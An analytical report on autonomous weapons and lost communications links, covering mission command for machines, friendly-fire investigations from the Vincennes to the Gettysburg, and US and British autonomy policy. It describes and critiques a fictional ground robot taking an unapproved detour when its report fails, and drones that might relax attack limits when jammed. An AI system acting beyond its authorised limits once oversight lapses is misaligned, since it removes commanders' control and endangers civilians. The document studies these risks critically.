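Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do. In a 2020 assessment, Bunker answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. The answer for mutual trust is "no" in both assessments, because a machine can't trust its commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the machine.

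The new ratings rest partly on a fictional story, so they are not experimental results. In the story, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on a ground robot. The orders are to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour after the robot has completed part of it.

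Hepworth and colleagues present this as initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. For a detour with a wounded soldier, they are probably right. But the order is ambiguous about whether the robot must wait for an answer after reporting a longer detour, while in the story 5% serves as a limit on what it may do without approval. The robot also repeats its mission and constraints before leaving, but nobody asks what it will do if a message fails.

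The same behaviour would be much more dangerous in a weapon. Suppose an armed drone may attack only within a certain square kilometre, and its target drives 200 metres outside it. If the drone may relax this limit when it can't reach its commander, an enemy who jams the link gives it more freedom to attack. Getting the commander's approval afterwards would not help anyone the drone had killed by mistake.

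### Testing whether a machine has understood

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two ways commanders already check that human subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's aim. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, timing and risks. An American aircraft attacked US Marines at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, and Madison and colleagues attribute part of the confusion there to relying on radio without meeting face to face.

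A machine can repeat an order correctly and still do the wrong thing. A lieutenant told to "destroy the launcher" will probably know to wait if children climb onto it, even if nobody mentioned children. Software may ignore them unless its designers or commander planned for such a case. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has properly defined what it would mean for the machine.

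A better equivalent of a back briefing would be to run the actual order in simulation many times, with buses, decoys and broken links, and see what the machine does. If it breaks no limits in 300 independent runs, its commander can be 95% confident that it would break one in fewer than about 1% of cases. But this applies only to situations like those in the simulation. An infantry team in a hurry may have no time for simulations, so engineers would have to test standard orders in advance and let the team change only a few settings.

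Copies of the same software can also repeat one misunderstanding. A lieutenant who misreads an order usually affects one platoon, but 200 drones running the same faulty program may all make the same mistake within minutes. Letting machines pass tasks to other machines adds to this risk, because the commander might check the first order but never see the later ones.

A human subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order and be punished for disobeying a lawful one. A commander who lets a lieutenant use initiative relies partly on that. Punishing a drone would achieve nothing, so a commander has to rely more on the limits placed on it.

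Mission command can still be useful for the parts of a task where a mistake does limited harm. A drone could choose its own route, height and time of arrival, for example. Its commander should set the permitted targets, area and end time, and these limits should stay the same when the link fails. In the village, this might mean the drone flies home while a real launcher escapes and later fires at the ship. Commanders would have to accept that possibility when they write the order.

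## What accident investigations found about control and communications

Commanders and crews with full authority to hold fire have shot down an airliner, shelled a hospital and killed pilots on their own side. Official investigators reconstructed several of these attacks from recordings and testimony. Their findings show what the people in charge believed and what others nearby already knew, which helps in assessing whether a better communications link would have helped.

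### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre.

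The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Altitude in the ship's computer | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | A sailor reports an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | The crew tells headquarters it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
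| 06:52 | 37 km | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| Just after 06:53:45 | Under 28 km | Over 11,000 feet | A sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 21 km | About 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The captain heard about the aircraft three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was also directing the fight with the gunboats.

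The F-14 report came from the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that queries an aircraft by radio and displays the code it sends back. The airliner sent only a code that civilian aircraft use, but one sailor's display briefly showed a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that he had selected the airliner at take-off and left his equipment set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code he saw.

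The sailor who reported that the airliner was descending had its correct altitude on his own display, and it never descended. The officer advising the captain on air defence also had the correct altitude on his display but passed the report on without checking. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. The captain was using a large screen that couldn't show altitude. When another officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it, but the aircraft's identification stayed the same.

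Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor was so sure he was watching an F-14 that he unconsciously made the evidence fit. The investigators also considered the simpler explanation that he read out the distance, which really was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude.

The joint task force's headquarters in Bahrain approved the attack on the condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. The task force commander had no time to check what the ship had told him, so his approval put a second person in charge without adding any information. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, had judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship and turned his attention elsewhere. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner.

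More bandwidth would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes. While people on board were reporting that the aircraft was descending, the ship's data link was automatically sending other units the correct, rising altitude. The crowded channel was the voice circuit inside the ship, which extra people had joined although it was meant for a few key officers. The crew had to keep switching to another circuit as the quality deteriorated.

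The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and ignoring warnings. Even so, Crowe recommended finding a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which takes one bit of data.

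### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired.

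The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry that found several causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq.

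The battery also had poor communications because its equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The poor link may also be partly why the battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although sending them would have taken very little data. But if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it might not have replied in that mode either.

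Even without a better communications link, waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

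In the other case, a Patriot computer classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how a battalion headquarters ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched. The headquarters had a working link to the battery but did not foresee what its order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found weak links throughout the air-defence system. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a poor connection even to its own battalion, although planners tended to assume that Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and radar aircraft shared what they saw. The panel also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more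 than 4,000 to one.

The Patriot computer's alarms were much less reliable than its overall record suggested. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 missions, or about one in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that had watched thousands of aircraft pass without a false alarm would still have been unwise to trust the next alarm.

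John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a study of why Patriot crews trusted the computer so much. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. They practised fixed drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with such limited training. In a later paper quoted by Breaking Defense (2017), Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

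Better training and better links would each have helped less without the other. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the Army asked in a briefing for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft, and said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. A crew used to concentrating on missiles might not have used a better link to check on the Tornado, and even a more sceptical crew would have had few ways to resolve its doubts in a minute over a relay.

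### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing as many as 23 civilians. A US special forces team and Afghan troops were searching a village, and the team's commander believed the vehicles carried fighters coming to attack them. A Predator drone, a smaller predecessor of the Reaper, had followed the vehicles for more than three hours.

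The ground commander, who had to decide what to do about the convoy, had no video and depended on information from four other groups. The Predator's crew in Nevada watched live video and spoke to the ground team by radio. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent their observations to the crew by chat message. Staff at two headquarters in Afghanistan also followed the operation.

When the analysts reported children, the Predator's crew questioned the report, and the ground team later heard about adolescents. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the two headquarters for failing to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. At the time of the attack, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the troops and driving away.

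Each person who passed on a report could remove some of the doubt from it. If an uncertain observation goes through three people, and each passes it on unchanged 70% of the time (an illustrative value), the commander hears the original version only about one time in three. The people in the chain also tend to change reports in the same direction, because they all know what the commander fears.

The commander would probably have gained more from reading the analysts' messages himself than from seeing the video, and the messages would have needed only a tiny fraction of the data. The video might have helped, since it would at least have shown him which way the vehicles were going. But the Predator's crew misjudged the same video for hours, and he was more worried about an attack than they were. The helicopter crews were the closest observers, but they had joined the operation late and had accepted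 that the target was hostile. They stopped firing when they saw women among the survivors.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that fires heavy guns from its side, attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to US forces. The crew had meant to attack a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

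Central Command's investigators found that the crew had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the list of places they were forbidden to attack. Some of the aircraft's communications equipment then failed in flight. The crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages, but their voice radios still worked.

Afghan troops supplied the correct coordinates of the Taliban-held building, but the gunship had moved several miles away because its crew thought someone had fired a missile at it. From there, its targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the Afghans' description and chose the hospital. The US ground commander, who authorised the attack, could not see either building.

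About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The headquarters had the hospital on its list of protected places, but nobody noticed the match. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m., and MSF reached an American officer by telephone at about 2:20. A radio order to stop could have reached the gunship in seconds, but the headquarters and the ground commander did not understand what was happening until about 2:37. By then, according to the investigators, the gunship had stopped firing.

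With a working message link, the staff at Bagram could have sent the crew the missing list after take-off. Of these cases, Kunduz therefore most clearly supports better communications equipment, although someone would still have had to notice that the list was missing. Video might also have made the staff look more closely at the target. But they already had the most useful information, a set of coordinates fewer than 20 characters long. A computer could have compared it with the list in a fraction of a second.

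### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at another F/A-18, and that missile passed close enough to shake the aircraft before falling into the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

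The carrier and its escorts had entered the Red Sea only seven days before. A few hours before the shootdown, they had launched their first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected.

The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn that someone may be about to fire on a friendly aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use it. Sending one word takes so little data that the radio link's capacity was hardly the obstacle. The warning could help only if somebody who knew where the F/A-18s were also realised that the cruiser was about to shoot at them.

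The Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to Janes. Forceful backup means sailors speak up, and insist if necessary, when they think a superior is making a mistake. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner did so once, which was evidently not enough to prevent the shootdown.

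Air Force Times also lists rushed training and failed equipment among the causes. Working equipment might therefore have prevented the shootdown even without more link capacity. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat. A carrier's fighters return to it after every mission, so its escorts can practise distinguishing them from missiles before a deployment.

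### What more bandwidth could have changed

| Attack | Time to decide | Who had better information | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, Vincennes | Under 4 minutes | Crew members with the altitude on their screens | Misleading reports, little time |
| Tornado, Patriot | About 1 minute | Probably the battalion headquarters | Missing link, misleading classification, little time |
| Convoy, Uruzgan | Hours | Analysts in Florida | Misleading reports, a commander who couldn't see |
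| Hospital, Kunduz | About a minute for headquarters to check the coordinates | Headquarters, from its list | Failed equipment, wrong target, a commander who couldn't see |
| F/A-18, Gettysburg | Minutes | The carrier group | Misidentification, little time, poor teamwork |

A very short message might have stopped any of these attacks. "Aircraft is climbing", "children in the vehicles" and "those coordinates are a hospital" each fit in the 100 bytes allowed for a veto. More communications capacity could have helped the Patriot crew and perhaps the gunship's crew, mainly by restoring an ordinary connection. In Uruzgan, people already had plenty of video but misinterpreted some of it.

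Lack of time also only partly explains these mistakes. The Patriot crew had a minute and might have avoided the mistake by waiting. The officer on the Vincennes needed only a second or two to look at the altitude. In Uruzgan, hours of watching gave people more opportunities to confirm what they already believed.

Giving authority to whoever has the best view wouldn't reliably solve the problem either. The Predator's crew saw far more of the convoy than the ground commander did, and they were among those most convinced that it was hostile. It would be safer to let several people, including the analysts, stop an attack, and to require someone to resolve their objections before anyone fires. This takes time, which a captain facing a supersonic missile does not have.

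The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries seem to teach opposite lessons about trusting computers because their computers were doing different jobs. The Vincennes's Aegis system measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew misjudged the aircraft. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft. The Patriot computer inferred from a flight path what kind of object it was tracking. The inference was wrong and the crew believed it, a case of the automation bias that experimenters have studied. Crews have good reason to trust a measurement more than a classification, so a screen should make clear which it is showing.

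None of these investigators blamed enemy jamming. American forces in these cases could usually reach each other by radio, so the cases probably understate how often a broken link is the main problem in a war like Ukraine's. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no radio, so even a one-word warning would have been useless.

### What the investigations can't establish

Investigators know how an attack ended, so they can easily pick out the one correct report among many wrong or irrelevant ones. The captain of the Vincennes heard that the aircraft might be commercial, but also that it was a fighter, that it was speeding up and that it wasn't answering. Intelligence staff had warned of an attack that weekend. The investigators tried to judge him by what he knew at the time, and found no negligence. Judging him this way is fair, but it doesn't show whether another captain would have made a better decision.

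Witnesses can misremember when things happened. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet before or at the moment of firing. The ship's recordings show that one such reading, taken at a distance of six miles, came 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Without those recordings, investigators might have accepted that the airliner had descended before the ship fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe himself first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. The investigation showed that it was climbing inside the corridor.

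Armed forces also investigate themselves. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for the task force that had approved the shot. After Kunduz, MSF asked for an independent international inquiry and did not get one. The public versions of these reports leave out names, weapon settings and other details, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is secret. Outsiders therefore can't check some of the most important points, such as how often the computer misclassified aircraft in tests.

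An inquiry into one attack may also examine only the crew's actions when the cause lies in decisions made years before. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot cases to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. It cites the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley similarly thinks designers, trainers and commanders had made the Patriot losses almost inevitable before the war began.

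The biggest gap in accident investigations is the lack of comparable cases that ended well. Suppose 100 officers pass on reports without checking them, and one of those reports leads to the loss of an airliner. Investigators will find an unchecked report in that case, but they would have found one in the other 99 cases too. They can't tell from the accident alone how much the habit raised the risk. The Patriot crews' quick reactions and trust in their computer also helped them engage all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

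Holding fire can also be a mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark never fired at the aircraft. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The captain of the Vincennes had the Stark in mind when he fired 14 months later. The day before, another American ship, USS Halsey, had warned away a possibly threatening Iranian F-14 without shooting. Recordings of encounters like the Halsey's would show whether crews that hold fire check their information more carefully or are just luckier.

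## What military policy and international law require when the link fails

Once a crew loses contact with a weapon, the weapon can follow only the orders it already has. Military rules and the law of war limit those orders. The most detailed public rules are probably in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public. On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current policy.

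### Lost communications in the two directives

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version keeps the phrase. Neither version defines "appropriate" or requires a person to approve each attack or stay in contact with the weapon. A commander who studies a village, sets narrow limits and releases a drone that has no radio has exercised judgment in this sense, though whether that is enough depends on the weapon and the place.

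| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | The same |
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule; jamming and poor communications count as causes of failure |
| Limits that the attack must stay within | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | End the attack or ask the operator | The same |
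| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Automatic defence without senior approval | Crewed ships, vehicles and bases | Those, and uncrewed craft too |

The 2012 version set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats. If communications failed, for example because of jamming, the weapon could stay locked on a target that an authorised operator had already selected and finish the attack, but it could not select a new one.

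The 2023 version leaves this rule out, but senior officials could already approve exceptions to it under the 2012 version. Under the 2023 version, a drone that starts choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need senior approval even if crews normally use them semi-autonomously. An attack drone that chooses its own targets when jammed would therefore have needed approval from top Pentagon officials under either version.

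Engineers may still prefer the old rule because it was easy to test. They could cut the link a thousand times and count how often the drone went after a new target, whereas "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify anything they can count.

The 2023 version also explicitly allows some risk. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those from jamming, but "minimise" means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A drone that always flew home when jammed would be very safe but nearly useless against an army with many jammers.

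With a limit on time alone, a drone flying at 90 km/h could travel 45 kilometres in half an hour and reach a great many people. The new limit on area addresses this, but both limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend. Limits ranging from one square kilometre for five minutes to a hundred square kilometres for a day could comply.

A weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits has to end the attack or get further instructions from its operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. The 2023 version is therefore fairly clear that a drone must stop attacking if it reaches the edge of its permitted area after losing contact. Inside the area, it may keep attacking if officials approved it to operate that way.

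### Duties at each level

Most of the directive's duties apply to people far from any battlefield. Unless an exemption applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before a company or service begins formal development. Officials at the same level must approve it again before units receive it. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

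The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review. The 2023 clause dropped that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review each weapon.

The services train operators and certify that they understand what the weapon does under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Regional commanders may not use or modify a weapon in ways officials have not approved. A brigade whose drones keep losing their links therefore can't load software that lets the drones select and attack targets without an operator unless officials approve it.

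The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. That duty gives little help to an operator who has lost the link. The requirement for clear controls is more useful. They must show which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take. For example, a good control screen would tell the operator before launch whether the weapon will stop, finish its attack or keep searching if it loses its link.

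Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, ran the relevant policy office when the 2023 version of the policy came out. He told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. A weapon that searches a town without a communications link could in principle pass the review.

It is hard to tell how closely projects follow such rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all ten projects were weapons, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines came from a memo without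 the force of a directive. But officials who approve an autonomous weapon for use have to verify that monitoring is in place.

### Automatic defence without senior approval

Both versions exempt some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, because a crew under missile attack has little time. The 2012 exemption covered local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks, provided the weapon did not select people as targets. Aegis and Phalanx in their automatic modes fit this description.

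In 2023 the Pentagon widened the exemption. A defensive weapon no longer has to be on the ship or base it protects, as long as a network connects the two. The exemption also covers weapons that defend uncrewed boats, vehicles and aircraft, even if the attack is not especially fast or large. The targets must be equipment, so the ban on targeting people remains.

The original reason for the exemption is weaker for uncrewed craft. A sailor who lets Phalanx fire automatically is protecting a few hundred lives, while a boat with nobody aboard can be replaced. The boat's supervisor may also be ashore and able to stop the gun only over a satellite link.

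Under the definitions in the 2023 version, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even when something fails, and jamming is a listed cause of failure. On a strict reading, a boat whose gun keeps firing after the radio link drops is not supervised, so it falls outside the exemption and needs senior approval. The simplest way to comply would be to make the gun hold fire whenever it loses contact. But an enemy could then stop the gun from firing by jamming the link, so navies will probably look for a looser reading.

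### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It requires a rewrite of the directive and a review every year to keep up with advances in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary to ask whether anyone had properly analysed the risks of such quick changes. He worried about attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and about host countries closing their bases to American forces after an accident. He argued that an enemy might even cause such an accident deliberately by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had put into service too fast. One obvious way would be to jam a drone that chooses its own targets once it loses its link.

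The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the text. It published the 2012 and 2023 versions, but it has changed important targeting guidance without announcing it.

Congress could set limits that the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to put safeguards into the annual defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

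### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved the unannounced change, a revision to its doctrine for joint targeting. The doctrine sets out the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It isn't classified, but the public can't read it. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the revision and reported on it in June, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries that report.

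A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI does so and a person monitors. It says the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a summary in Russian, reports that the doctrine tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI's output without human control.

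If people monitor an action instead of starting it, they can veto an attack but no longer have to approve it, so a broken link would no longer prevent one. The chapter describes what may happen later and gives crews no permission to do anything now, but officers planning future weapons will presumably read it as a guide.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The first claim depends on which decisions are critical. The second is true only if the Pentagon doesn't count the Phalanx gun's software as AI, because Phalanx has selected and fired at targets by itself for decades.

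Keeping a person in the loop may also achieve less than the official implied. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button by itself doesn't demonstrate control. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested asking how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can reconstruct its decisions. For a drone that may be jammed, these questions are more useful than a general promise to keep a person in the loop, although a drone that doesn't come back may leave no record of its decisions.

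### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time or that people set limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

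British policy therefore doesn't require a working link in every case. "Context-appropriate", like the American "appropriate", allows sensible differences between a missile over the open sea and a truck in a street, but neither term specifies which differences are sensible. A crew would need a more exact order, for example that a drone over a built-up area must abandon its attack if it loses contact before an operator has chosen the target.

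### The duty to call off an attack

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

The most relevant text for a lost link is Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but accepts many of the protocol's rules as binding custom.

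Article 57 does not specify whether an army must keep the ability to cancel an attack. If a bus pulls up beside a targeted truck and nobody on the attacking side can see it, the danger to the bus has not "become apparent" to them. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether being unable to see the bus excuses the attacker or is something the attacker should have prevented.

### Whether limits set before launch are enough

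One side holds that the law places duties on people, who can meet them before launch if they choose a suitable weapon and limit its targets, area and time tightly enough. Armies have long used shells and missiles that nobody can call back, and few lawyers think these are unlawful for that reason. Requiring a link could also do harm, because a unit barred from using a precise drone under jamming may fire thirty artillery shells at the same truck instead.

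The other side replies that a shell lands roughly where someone aimed it, usually within a minute or so. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where, and so can hardly weigh the military value of a particular truck against the harm to people standing next to it. On this view, someone has to judge the actual circumstances of each attack and be able to intervene. An army that chooses a weapon without a link also chooses not to receive information that might oblige it to stop the attack. It is also illegal to attack soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and a drone that targets people may not recognise a surrender.

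The two sides differ largely over how long a judgment stays valid. Suppose civilians come within range of the blast at random, λ times an hour on average, and T hours pass between the last look at the target and the impact. If nobody was there at the last look, the chance that at least one civilian arrives in the meantime is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

On a road with a civilian car every ten minutes, a shell that flies for 40 seconds has a 6% chance of meeting one. A drone that searches for 20 minutes before striking has an 86% chance. On a road with one civilian car a day, the same drone has a chance of 1.4%, which is lower than the shell's on the busy road. (This treats every arrival as still being there at impact, so it overstates the danger from passing cars.)

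This supports the first side in principle, since a weapon that nobody can stop may be safer in an empty place than an ordinary shell in a busy one. But the argument weakens quickly where people live. λ is also seldom known in a war, because estimating it requires recent observation of the road, and people change their routes when fighting starts.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), offers a way to compare the two positions. It divides the means of control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and interaction between people and the machine. Limits on the weapon include restricting its targets, range and running time, and whether it switches itself off. Limits on its surroundings include using it only where there are no civilians,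 or keeping civilians out of the area. Interaction includes supervising the weapon and being able to intervene.

When the link fails, people can no longer supervise the weapon or intervene, so the other limits on its use have to be strict enough to compensate. Boulanin and colleagues expect the right combination of limits to vary with the situation.

The ICRC itself goes further and wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Since 2021 it has recommended that these restrictions include effective supervision and timely intervention. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that keeps searching after it loses contact, but not one that switches itself off.

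### A ship's missile defence

Both sides can accept most automatic defence against missiles because the targets are fast objects with nobody aboard. The attack happens near the ship and lasts seconds, and an officer a few metres from the controls can stop the weapon without a radio. This kind of defence therefore includes all the kinds of control in the SIPRI and ICRC report.

The risk of a mistaken shot depends more on how long the crew leaves the automatic mode on than on how long the interceptor flies. Suppose something harmless meets the firing criteria once in 100 hours on average. If the crew enables automatic fire for one minute when a missile appears, the chance of a mistaken shot is about 0.02%. If they leave it on for a 12-hour night, the chance is 11%. An officer who keeps the firing key at red until a threat appears therefore limits the weapon's time in automatic mode as well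 as keeping a veto.

Near an airport, targeting criteria loose enough to include slow aircraft may also include airliners. Human supervision doesn't guarantee that airliners will be spared either. The crew of the USS Vincennes had complete control of their missiles when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

The second side's objection is stronger when the defended ship is an uncrewed boat on a busy route, because no sailor's life depends on shooting first. Holding fire after the link is lost seems reasonable there, even if some boats are destroyed as a result.

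### A drone sent to a town without a link

People had sent the drones to a petrol station in the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, so the strike is not the best test of the dispute. A petrol station is normally civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. If this one did not, attacking it was illegal whether or not a pilot was steering the drones.

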